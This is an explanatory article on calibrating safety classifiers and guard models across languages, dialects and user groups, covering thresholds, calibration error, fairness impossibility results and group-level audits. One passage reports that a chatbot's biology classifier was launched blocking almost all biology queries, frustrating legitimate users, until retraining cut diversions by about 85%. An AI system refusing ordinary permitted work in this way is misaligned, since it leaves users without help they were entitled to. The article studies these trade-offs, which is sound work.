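# Calibration of AI safety classifiers across languages, dialects and user groups

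## Harm scores, thresholds and calibration

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm, so that a system can block the text, send it to a human reviewer or let it pass. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' requests and the chatbot's replies. The score is a number from 0 to 1, and engineers usually read it as a probability, so about 80 of every 100 messages that score 0.8 should be harmful. A classifier is calibrated if, at every score, the proportion of messages that are harmful matches the score.

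A classifier can be calibrated over all messages but miscalibrated for particular groups. It can score messages in one dialect too high and messages in one language too low, and the two errors can offset each other in the overall figures. Speakers of the dialect then have harmless posts removed, while speakers of the language receive abuse that the system missed. Research on the problem ranges from the labels people give training examples to multicalibration, a theory and family of algorithms for calibrating scores within many overlapping groups at once.

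### From a text to a decision

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes how social networks usually moderate a comment. The platform first compares it with a database of known violating material and, if nothing matches, publishes it, typically within seconds. Classifiers and users then flag suspect comments, which go to human moderators unless the platform removes them automatically. Appeals and restorations follow.

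Scoring a post and deciding what to do with it are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a different system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to reviewers. A threshold is the score at or above which the system acts. Suppose a platform blocks comments at 0.9 and sends anything from 0.5 up to 0.9 to review. A comment that scores 0.62 goes to a reviewer, but the same comment would stay up without review if it scored 0.48. If the scores for one dialect run 0.15 too high, its speakers get different outcomes even though the same thresholds apply to everyone.

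Companies choose their thresholds and change them. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Meta announced that it would automatically remove more content where a violation was extremely likely. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). Scores also affect the order of human review, because Meta ranks posts in the queue by severity, speed of sharing and likelihood of violation.

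Machines have taken over more of that queue during 2026. By June, large language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company wanted to reach 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) reports that the new systems cover the languages used by 98% of people online, whereas the earlier systems covered around 80 languages. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

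Meta reports that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Some of its employees told the *Guardian* that the systems misread nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts may well be true, because Meta's figures are averages, and an average can improve while performance in some languages gets worse.

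The classifier used with a chatbot is often a guard model, a safety classifier built from a language model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain that a guard model usually classifies either the user's request alone or the request and reply together as safe or unsafe, and names a category of harm if unsafe. The score comes from the relative weight the model gives to "safe" and "unsafe", which does not by itself make it a reliable probability.

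Other services return scores directly. The service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide returns a score for each of thirteen categories. In the guide's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and is flagged overall. The guide tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. It also warns that policies tied to particular scores may need recalibration because OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model.

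A flagged request is not always refused. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to the chatbot models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. If a classifier flags a request, such as a virology question, a less capable model usually answers instead. The classifiers also check files and web search results, so a user can trigger a block with text someone else wrote.

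### Ten messages

The messages and scores in the table are invented. The third column gives the verdict of a reader who knows the full context. As before, the system blocks messages that score 0.9 or higher and sends those from 0.5 up to 0.9 for review, and either action counts as a flag.

| Message | Score | Harmful? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know your street. Sleep with the lights on. | 0.95 | yes | blocked |
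| Happy Pride to every queer in this town! | 0.90 | no | blocked |
| Your kind should be driven out of here. | 0.85 | yes | reviewed |
| Pay the fee today or we destroy your parcel. | 0.60 | yes | reviewed |
| That exam absolutely killed me. | 0.50 | no | reviewed |
| He called my sister a parasite and nobody objected. | 0.40 | no | passed |
| This damn bus is late again. | 0.30 | no | passed |
| Don't mention our chats to your parents. | 0.15 | yes | passed |
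| Is the library open on Sunday? | 0.10 | no | passed |
| Thanks for the soup recipe. | 0.05 | no | passed |

Four of the ten messages are harmful, so the *base rate* is 40%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that the system flags. It flags two of the six, the Pride greeting and the exam complaint, so the rate is 33%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful messages that the system fails to flag. It misses one of the four, the request for secrecy, so the rate is 25%. If the review threshold were raised from 0.5 to 0.7, the system would no longer flag the exam complaint or the parcel scam. The false-positive rate would fall to 17%, and the miss rate would rise to 50%.

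A false-positive rate or a miss rate can mislead badly when reported without the other. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran a list of offensive words over test messages in eleven languages. The Hindi messages were in Latin letters, but the list's Hindi entries were in Devanagari, so nothing matched. Hindi therefore had the lowest false-positive rate, 0%, even though the list missed 100% of the hateful Hindi messages that contained no slurs.

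The share of flags that are mistakes depends on the base rate. Real traffic contains proportionally far fewer harmful messages than this table. If the classifier keeps the same two error rates on 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 75 harmful messages and flags 3,300 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags are wrong.

### Ranking well and scoring accurately

*Discrimination* is the classifier's ability to rank harmful messages above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful messages caught against the share of harmless ones flagged as the threshold changes. AUC also equals the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful message has the higher score. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the harmful message scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 18/24 = 0.75. The other six pairs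 all involve the Pride greeting or the request for secrecy. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Write $S$ for the score, and let $Y$ be 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = p) = p \quad \text{for every score } p.$$

Calibration is a property of a collection of messages, so it can't be checked on a single message. Sabadin and colleagues give a case much like the request for secrecy in the table. A 13-year-old receives the same line from an unknown adult and from an older sibling who is writing about a surprise present. A classifier that receives only the text has to give both messages the same score. If 15 in every 100 messages with that wording come from someone dangerous, the calibrated score is 0.15, and a system with a threshold of 0.5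 will miss all 15 even though its classifier is well calibrated.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. For example, a classifier could give each of the same ten messages a score of 0.40. Its calibration would be perfect, because exactly 40% of the messages are harmful. But every harmful message would tie with every harmless one, so the AUC would be 0.5, and any threshold would flag either all ten messages or none.

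Another classifier might give every harmful message a score of 1.00 and every harmless one 0.70. It ranks the messages perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But its average score is 0.82 where the base rate is 0.40, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the library question along with the death threat. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes every error, and *recalibration*, which adjusts a trained classifier's scores without retraining it, could lower the scores while keeping their order. Neither change would help the constant classifier identify harmful messages, because its scores carry no information about which messages are harmful.

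*Calibration*, a paper on predictive models in medicine, notes that a model can have good discrimination, meaning it separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients well, and still overestimate every patient's risk. It also notes that published evaluations cover calibration far less often than discrimination.

The most common summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the messages into $B$ bins of similar scores. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ messages, with average score $\bar p_b$ and observed share of harm $\bar y_b$, then

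$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr|.$$

For the original scores in the table, three equal bins give:

| Scores | Messages | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Gap × share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.16. Liu and colleagues note that people in the field typically regard an ECE above 0.10 as poor. Ten messages are far too few for a serious estimate, though. The sum also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. Here they are too low in the bottom bin and too high in the other two.

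Not all published figures use this formula. Liu and colleagues compare the model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label was right, so a harmless message with a harm score of 0.05 counts as a correct answer given with 95% confidence. The formula above compares harm scores with how often messages are harmful, and it applies more directly to questions about over-blocking. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* makes the same kind of comparison for tumours.

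Calibration matters for decisions because it lets a company derive a threshold from its own priorities. Let a wrongful block cost $c_F$ and a missed harm cost $c_M$. Blocking a message with score $p$ costs $(1-p)\,c_F$ on average, and passing it costs $p\,c_M$, so blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold should be 0.1. This assumes that the score $p$ is the real rate of harm among messages with that score. If messages in a dialect score 0.2 but only 5 in 100 are harmful, the system blocks them even though the company's own weighing of the two errors favors letting them through.

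Anthropic applied similar reasoning to biology in a more extreme form. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, knowing that this would produce many false positives and frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. This was possible because the new classifier separates harmless questions from risky ones more finely, leaving fewer harmless ones inside the safety margin.

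### Who bears the errors

Over-blocking harmless speech hurts the writer first, then the people who would have read it. On a social network, the writer loses a post or an account. With a chatbot, a student or a nurse gets a weaker answer or none, and is sometimes still charged, because Anthropic bills for some requests that its classifiers stop before any reply begins. In a 2025 declaration quoted by EFF, an American digital-rights group, experts from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship".

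Harmful content that a classifier misses hurts someone other than the person who wrote it, such as the target of a threat, a child in a chat, or a stranger whom a chatbot user means to hurt. Sabadin and colleagues cite an Amnesty International report that Meta's moderation failed to detect and respond properly to content against Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia. These victims often have nothing to appeal, because the system made no decision about them that they could see.

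Sabadin and colleagues argue that the same communities tend to suffer both over-blocking and missed harm. They attribute this to classifiers' reliance on vocabulary and surface form, which leads them to misclassify a community's ordinary speech as abuse and miss abuse in forms they have not learned. The evidence for this overlap is still thin, because most studies of over-blocking concern varieties of English, while most studies of missed harm concern low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training. The three researchers also disclose ties to a company that develops detectors of harmful behaviour. They are still right to warn that lowering a classifier's sensitivity to spare a dialect's speakers from false flags also leaves those speakers with less protection.

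### What a group is

When people complain that a classifier treats a group badly, the group can be any of several sets of messages. It may be all texts in one language or dialect, such as Arabic or African American English. It may be texts in one script, because a classifier can handle Hindi in Devanagari and fail on Hindi in Latin letters, or the reverse. It may be texts that mention certain people, whoever wrote them, since words such as "gay" or "Black" can raise a score by themselves. Or it may be everything that certain users write.

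These sets overlap but are not identical. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English, or if their authors identified as African American. A Black lawyer who tweets in standard English belongs to the author group but not the dialect group, while a white teenager who uses the dialect's grammar belongs only to the dialect group. Another study in their survey, of prominent drag queens on Twitter, grouped texts by author and found that many of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The Pride greeting in the table is grouped by whom it mentions, regardless of who wrote it.

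The information an auditor needs also depends on the group being checked. Software can detect a message's language, script and many identity words from the text, with some mistakes. It cannot reliably detect characteristics of the author, such as race or first language, and the platform may have no record of them. An auditor can therefore check calibration for Arabic using labelled Arabic messages, but checking it for Arab users also requires information about who wrote the messages.

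## Why a classifier can be calibrated overall and wrong for one group

An overall calibration check pools every group's messages, so the largest groups mostly determine the result. Scores for a dialect with few messages can be far off without changing it much. Comparing error rates between groups doesn't reliably reveal this problem, because those rates can differ sharply even when every score is accurate.

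### One score, two rates of harm

A classifier gives 10,000 messages a score of 0.7, and 7,000 of them are harmful, so the score looks exactly right. The same messages come from two dialects:

| | Dialect A | Dialect B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages scored 0.7 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful | 6,480 | 520 | 7,000 |
| Harmless | 2,520 | 480 | 3,000 |
| Share harmful | 72% | 52% | 70% |

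The score is 0.02 too low for dialect A and 0.18 too high for dialect B. Dialect A has nine times as many messages, so the errors cancel across all messages. With a threshold of 0.6, the system blocks all 10,000 messages. In dialect B, 48% of the blocked messages are harmless, compared with 28% in dialect A.

Accurate scores would be 0.72 and 0.52, and the same threshold would then block dialect A's messages and pass dialect B's. Passing dialect B's messages would spare 480 harmless ones but let through 520 harmful ones, some of them probably aimed at other speakers of the dialect. A company that chose 0.6 by weighing the two errors treats wrongly blocking a harmless message as 1.5 times as bad as missing a harmful one. By that weighting, blocking dialect B's messages is as bad as missing 720 harmful messages (480 × 1.5), while passing them misses only 520. Someone who finds 520 missed messages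 intolerable could argue for a lower threshold, but that wouldn't justify using inaccurate scores.

Miscalibration is easier to overlook in a smaller group. If dialect B supplied only 100 of the 10,000 messages, and 52 of those were harmful, the overall rate would still be 70% if the rate in dialect A were 70.2%. Comparing false-positive rates would not reveal the problem either. Every message in this batch has the same score, so the system blocks all the harmless messages in both dialects, and both false-positive rates are 100%.

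*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from COMPAS, software that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The scores do not take gender into account. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools to avoid this error.

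### Accurate scores, unequal errors

Now take a classifier that gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.8. Two groups have 1,000 messages each, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages scored 0.2 | 500 (100 harmful) | 900 (180 harmful) |
| Messages scored 0.8 | 500 (400 harmful) | 100 (80 harmful) |
| Base rate | 50% | 26% |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 20 of 740 = 2.7% |
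| Miss rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 180 of 260 = 69% |
| Share of blocked messages that are harmful | 80% | 80% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups: exactly 20% of each group's messages that score 0.2 are harmful, as are exactly 80% of those that score 0.8. Yet someone comparing false-positive rates would conclude that the classifier is biased against group A, and someone comparing miss rates would conclude that it fails the people targeted by group B's harmful messages. The error rates differ because the two groups have different proportions of low-risk and high-risk messages. Most of group B's messages are low-risk, but there are so many of them that they include most of the group's harmful messages. The 180 harmful messages that the classifier misses still reach their targets, but the unequal error rates do not prove that it is miscalibrated.

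Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) give a weather example in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A forecaster predicts the chance of rain a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities, giving 0.8 for each day in one city and 0.2 for each day in the other. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were excellent. The mayor of the rainy city can still complain that its sunny days got a much gloomier forecast than the other city's equally sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

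### The impossibility results

A 2016 dispute over COMPAS risk scores involved the same difficulty. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants with a high-risk score, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first finding follows from the second when the groups have different base rates.

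The proof is a short formula. Write $p$ for the base rate and PPV, or positive predictive value, for the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate}).$$

The first factor in the formula is the number of harmful messages for each harmless one. The second is the number of harmless messages the system flags for each harmful one it flags, which is a quarter when PPV is 80%. The third is the share of harmful messages the system catches. The formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.26/0.74 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.31 = 2.7% for group B and 20% for group A. If group B had the same PPV but group A's miss rate of 20%, its false-positive rate would be 7%, still well below group A's. So when base rates differ and flags are equally reliable but imperfect, at least one error rate has to differ between the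 groups.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova calculated that matching the white false-positive rate, while keeping high scores equally reliable, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. Moving a shared threshold doesn't close the gap in error rates between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap remained at every threshold.

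Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. Applied to moderation, their three conditions are:

- calibration within groups: in each group, a share $p$ of the messages scored $p$ is harmful;
- balance for the negative class: harmless messages have the same average score in both groups;
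- balance for the positive class: harmful messages have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly. To see why, note that calibrated scores in a group add up to its number of harmful messages. A hundred messages scored 0.2 contribute 20 to the total, and 20 of them are harmful. Let $x$ be the average score of harmless messages and $y$ that of harmful ones. A group with base rate $p$ must then satisfy

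$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p.$$

The equation is $0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$ for group A and $0.74x + 0.26y = 0.26$ for group B. Balance requires the same $x$ and $y$ in both equations, and the only solution is $x = 0$, $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. The actual averages for $x$ and $y$ are 0.32 and 0.68 in group A, and 0.22 and 0.38 in group B. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

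Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so the result applies to human moderators as well as software.

Giving up one of the balance conditions is of limited help. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that calibration is compatible with one equal-error condition. To satisfy both, the system must take the group with the smaller error, pick some of its cases at random, and replace their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated but carry less information. This method fails for groups A and B, because replacing every score in group B with its base rate of 0.26 would raise the average for its harmless messages from 0.22 to 0.26, still below group A's 0.32. Pleiss and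 colleagues find their own method unsatisfactory and suggest that in practice it may be better to choose one goal.

The two impossibility results still allow a classifier calibrated in each group to have equal error rates across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues compare average scores, and Chouldechova assumes that flags are equally reliable in every group, which group calibration does not guarantee when a classifier uses many different scores. Suppose a better classifier gave 356 of group B's messages a score of 0.58 and the other 644 a score of 0.08, with 208 and 52 harmful messages respectively. Those scores are calibrated to two decimal places. A threshold of 0.5 now produces a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 20%, the same as in group A. But only 58% of group B's blocked messages are harmful, compared with 80% of group A's. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and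 Vijaykumar, 2020) works out when such scores exist. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of turning group-calibrated scores into decisions that are equally reliable in every group.

A more speculative way to achieve both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across groups depends on people changing their behaviour. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that the two can coexist when the rule influences whether people comply. But social media users often respond to moderation by respelling banned words, so platforms shouldn't count on achieving both this way.

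Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a budget. For any scores that are calibrated overall,

$$\text{miscalibration} + \text{imbalance} = \text{MSE}\times\bigl[P(A\mid\text{harmful}) - P(A\mid\text{harmless})\bigr].$$

Miscalibration here is the difference between the groups' rates of harm at the same score. Imbalance is the difference between their average scores among messages of the same kind (harmful or harmless). Both are weighted by how much the groups overlap. MSE is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is group A's share of harmful messages minus its share of harmless ones.

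In the dialect example, the right-hand side is 0.21 × (0.926 − 0.840) = 0.018, and all of it is miscalibration because every message has the same score. For groups A and B, it is 0.16 × (0.658 − 0.403) = 0.041, and all of it is imbalance. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift unfairness between miscalibration and imbalance, while a more accurate classifier reduces the total. But the terms can be positive or negative, so unfairness in opposite directions can cancel, and a small total does not mean that each group is treated well.

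### One threshold or equal error rates

Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition to give up, but Corbett-Davies and Goel would give up equal error rates. They would estimate each case's risk as accurately as possible and usually apply one threshold to everyone, so that equally risky people get equal treatment. A moderation system would then treat a message with a 55% chance of being a threat the same way in Arabic as in English.

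One objection to comparing groups' error rates is that each rate averages over all of a group's cases, including many that are nowhere near the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Group B's false-positive rate is low because most of its harmless messages score 0.2, far below the threshold. If its members posted another 740 plainly harmless messages, the rate would halve to 1.4%, but the system would still block the same 20 harmless messages.

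Forcing false-positive rates to match across groups can hurt both groups. Using data from Broward County, Corbett-Davies and Goel supposed that the best threshold for detaining a defendant was a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equal false-positive rates would then require a threshold of 17% for one race and 31% for the other, so courts would detain some people whose risk was below 25% and release others whose risk was above it.

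A group's false-positive rate can fall because its scores get worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel averaged the scores of high-risk and low-risk Black defendants, which put more of these defendants below the threshold. By the time the false-positive rate for Black defendants fell to that of white defendants, the AUC had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. Similarly, if a moderation company scored all of group B's messages 0.26, it would block none of them. Its false-positive rate for the group would be 0%, but it would miss all 260 harmful messages.

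These are strong arguments against defining fairness as equal error rates. But the case for a single threshold assumes that the scores estimate real harm well, which is often doubtful in moderation. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Suppose annotators mark 80 of 100 dialect messages scored 0.8 as harmful, when fluent speakers would mark only 50. An audit that uses the annotators' labels will find perfect calibration at that score. Checking false-positive rates against the same labels won't reveal the problem, because the 30 misread messages count as correct blocks.

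A classifier can also be calibrated for every group while ignoring useful information. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that predicts defaults from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its scores may be calibrated for every race, yet it refuses creditworthy applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. Similarly, a moderation classifier might identify a message's language but be unable to tell harmful messages from harmless ones in that language, and so give them all the language's base rate. As with the constant classifier in the ten-message example, the system can then only block every message in that language or none.

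Partial versions of this can arise by accident. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited a rebuilt version of a published classifier for TikTok videos that reads at most 64 word pieces of each clip's speech and on-screen text. The software splits Vietnamese into more pieces than English, so the classifier reads less of a Vietnamese clip. They could not detect a resulting difference in its decisions, but a classifier that reads less text generally has less information to base its decisions on.

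*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) argues for equal error rates. Its *equalized odds* rule requires both false-positive and false-negative rates to match between groups. The looser *equal opportunity* rule requires only that people who deserve the good outcome have the same chance of getting it in each group. In moderation, the good outcome is that a message stays up, so equal opportunity means equal false-positive rates. A company can achieve equal opportunity by setting a separate threshold for each group, while equalized odds may also require making some decisions at random.

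Hardt and colleagues' best argument for matching error rates concerns incentives. If a company's classifier performs poorly in a small language and the company applies one threshold to every language, the speakers bear the burden and the company has little reason to improve. If error rates have to match, the company bears more of the burden until it collects better data. Hardt and colleagues estimated the lost profit for a lender using 301,536 American credit scores. One threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8%, and equalized odds kept 80.2%. Equalized odds reduced profit the most because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose scores were least informative.

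In moderation, users would bear part of the harm from equalizing the two groups' false-positive rates. To raise group B's rate to 20%, the system would have to block some of that group's messages scored 0.2 at random, removing 128 more harmless messages to catch 32 more harmful ones. To lower group A's rate to 2.7%, it would have to allow most of that group's messages scored 0.8, which would spare 86 harmless messages but let through 346 more harmful ones and raise the group's miss rate from 20% to 89%. Neither change makes much sense when the scores are accurate and the groups differ only in their mix of messages.

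Equal error rates are more useful as a check for possible problems than as a requirement, and Hardt and colleagues say that unequal rates do not prove unfairness. The check is also fairly easy to run, because measuring a group's false-positive rate requires only harmless messages from that group, not an estimate of its base rate.

How much each criterion matters also depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score whose reader sets the threshold. In moderation, human review resembles screening, and automatic removal or account suspension is closer to detention. A service such as OpenAI's, which returns scores to outside developers, resembles the clinical score and most needs calibration because it does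 not control the developers' thresholds.

Group calibration should still come first in all three settings. Without it, a company that sets one threshold unknowingly applies different standards to different groups. Once the scores are calibrated for each group, the company can decide openly whether the harm from errors justifies a different threshold for some group, as Corbett-Davies and Goel allow.

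### Three causes of a group's bad outcomes

Before looking for a cause, an auditor has to rule out chance. The largest gap in false-positive rates that Subasi and Chudziak found was 8 percentage points, between English clips and clips whose language the software could not identify. The rates were 2 errors in 12 harmless clips and 4 in 46, and the difference was not statistically significant. If a gap is statistically significant, it usually has one or more of three causes.

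A group has *shifted scores* when its scores are too high or too low, as in dialect B. The shift shows up as different rates of harmful messages at the same score, such as 52% in one group and 72% in another. The scores may still rank the group's messages well, in which case recalibration can correct them.

*Weak discrimination.* The classifier does a poor job of separating the group's harmful messages from its harmless ones. Suppose group C has the same 50% base rate as group A, and 500 of its messages score 0.4 and 500 score 0.6, with 200 and 300 harmful messages respectively. The scores are calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 the false-positive rate and the miss rate are both 40%, twice those of group A. Weak discrimination shows up as higher rates of both errors than in a group with a similar base rate, and as a lower AUC, here 0.6 instead of 0.8. Recalibration can't fix this, and changing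 the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. The classifier needs better training data or more context.

Human review does not fully protect against either problem. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that protecting groups from unequal flagging requires both fair ranking and fair calibration. It also argues that sending uncertain cases to human reviewers is fair only if the classifier's confidence is equally reliable in every group.

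Two groups can have different base rates, meaning that one has proportionally more harmful messages, even when the scores are accurate for both. Calibration then holds in each group, but the group with less harm typically has a lower false-positive rate and a higher miss rate, like group B. Shifted scores can produce the same difference in error rates, so the auditor needs to check calibration in each group before attributing the difference to the base rate.

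AUC does not cleanly separate this cause from weak discrimination. It is 0.80 in group A and 0.64 in group B, even though a given score means the same thing in both. A more direct test is to give fluent reviewers the 900 messages from group B that scored 0.2. If they can pick out most of the 180 harmful ones from the text alone, the classifier is missing something it could learn. If they can't, the text doesn't contain enough information, and a classifier that understood the language better would make much the same errors.

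## How calibration is measured group by group

An auditor checks calibration in each group by splitting the labelled messages into smaller sets, and small sets look miscalibrated by chance even when every score is right. Labels may also be missing for most of the messages a system let through. Both problems are worst for small languages and dialects, where the audit matters most.

### Chance errors in small groups

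Take one bin of $n$ messages from a perfectly calibrated classifier, where the true rate of harm is $p$. The observed share of harmful messages varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the centre is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected gap between score and observed rate is therefore

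$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar y - p| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

ECE averages the absolute values of these gaps, so chance errors in different bins never cancel. With ten equally filled bins and a harm rate of 0.2 in each, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE of about 0.11 on a group of 80 messages (8 per bin) and about 0.008 on a group of 18,000 (1,800 per bin). The smaller group's expected ECE is about 15 times higher and exceeds 0.10, the level that people in the field usually call poor. The figures are almost the same when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A group needs 1,000 messages to bring the chance error down to about 0.03.

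ECE also depends on the number of bins. The ten messages scored earlier have an ECE of 0.16 with three bins, 0.08 with two, and 0.37 if each message gets its own bin. Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel, while narrow ones hold too few messages to average out the noise. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, after a simple recalibration, more accurate networks looked better calibrated with some numbers of bins and worse calibrated with others.

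*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that ECE overstates calibration error most for well-calibrated models and small samples. Any binned estimate that is always positive overstates the error of a perfectly calibrated classifier, because the true error is zero. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias and the number of bins that minimises those bounds. An auditor can also square each gap instead of taking its absolute value, then estimate and subtract the $p(1-p)/n$ that chance adds to the expected squared gap. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses an estimator corrected this way.

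An auditor who wants to keep ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) can instead simulate the error that chance alone would produce. The auditor keeps every score in the group, gives each message an invented label that is harmful with probability equal to its score, and computes the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range a calibrated classifier would produce in a group of that size. An observed ECE inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration. Published subgroup figures, such as those for the Civil Comments collection of news-site comments, need the same check.

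### Measuring without bins

A smoothed ECE replaces bins with a sliding average. At each score, it compares scores with outcomes among messages with similar scores, giving the closest ones the most weight. A small change in one score therefore can't move a message abruptly from one bin to another. The width of the sliding window still has to be chosen, and *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the trade-off between noise and detail remains.

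A related quantity, smooth calibration error, limits how quickly the weights can change. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, define it as the largest value of

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,w(S)\,(Y-S)\,]\,\bigr|$$

over all weight functions $w$ that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. The largest value comes from weights that are positive where scores are too low and negative where they are too high, so the errors add up. The limit on slope stops the weights from flipping between neighbouring scores to match random noise. Without that limit, the expression equals the exact, unbinned ECE.

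The estimated cumulative calibration error, or ECCE, needs neither bins nor a window. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, define it for $n$ messages sorted by score as

$$\mathrm{ECCE} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{1\le i\le j\le n}\Bigl|\sum_{k=i}^{j}(y_k - s_k)\Bigr|,$$

where $s_k$ is the score and $y_k$ is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. To compute it, subtract each score from its outcome, keep a running total from the lowest score upward, and find the stretch over which the total changes most. For the ten messages:

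| Score | Outcome | Outcome minus score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0.15 | 1 | +0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.85 | 1 | +0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.85 |
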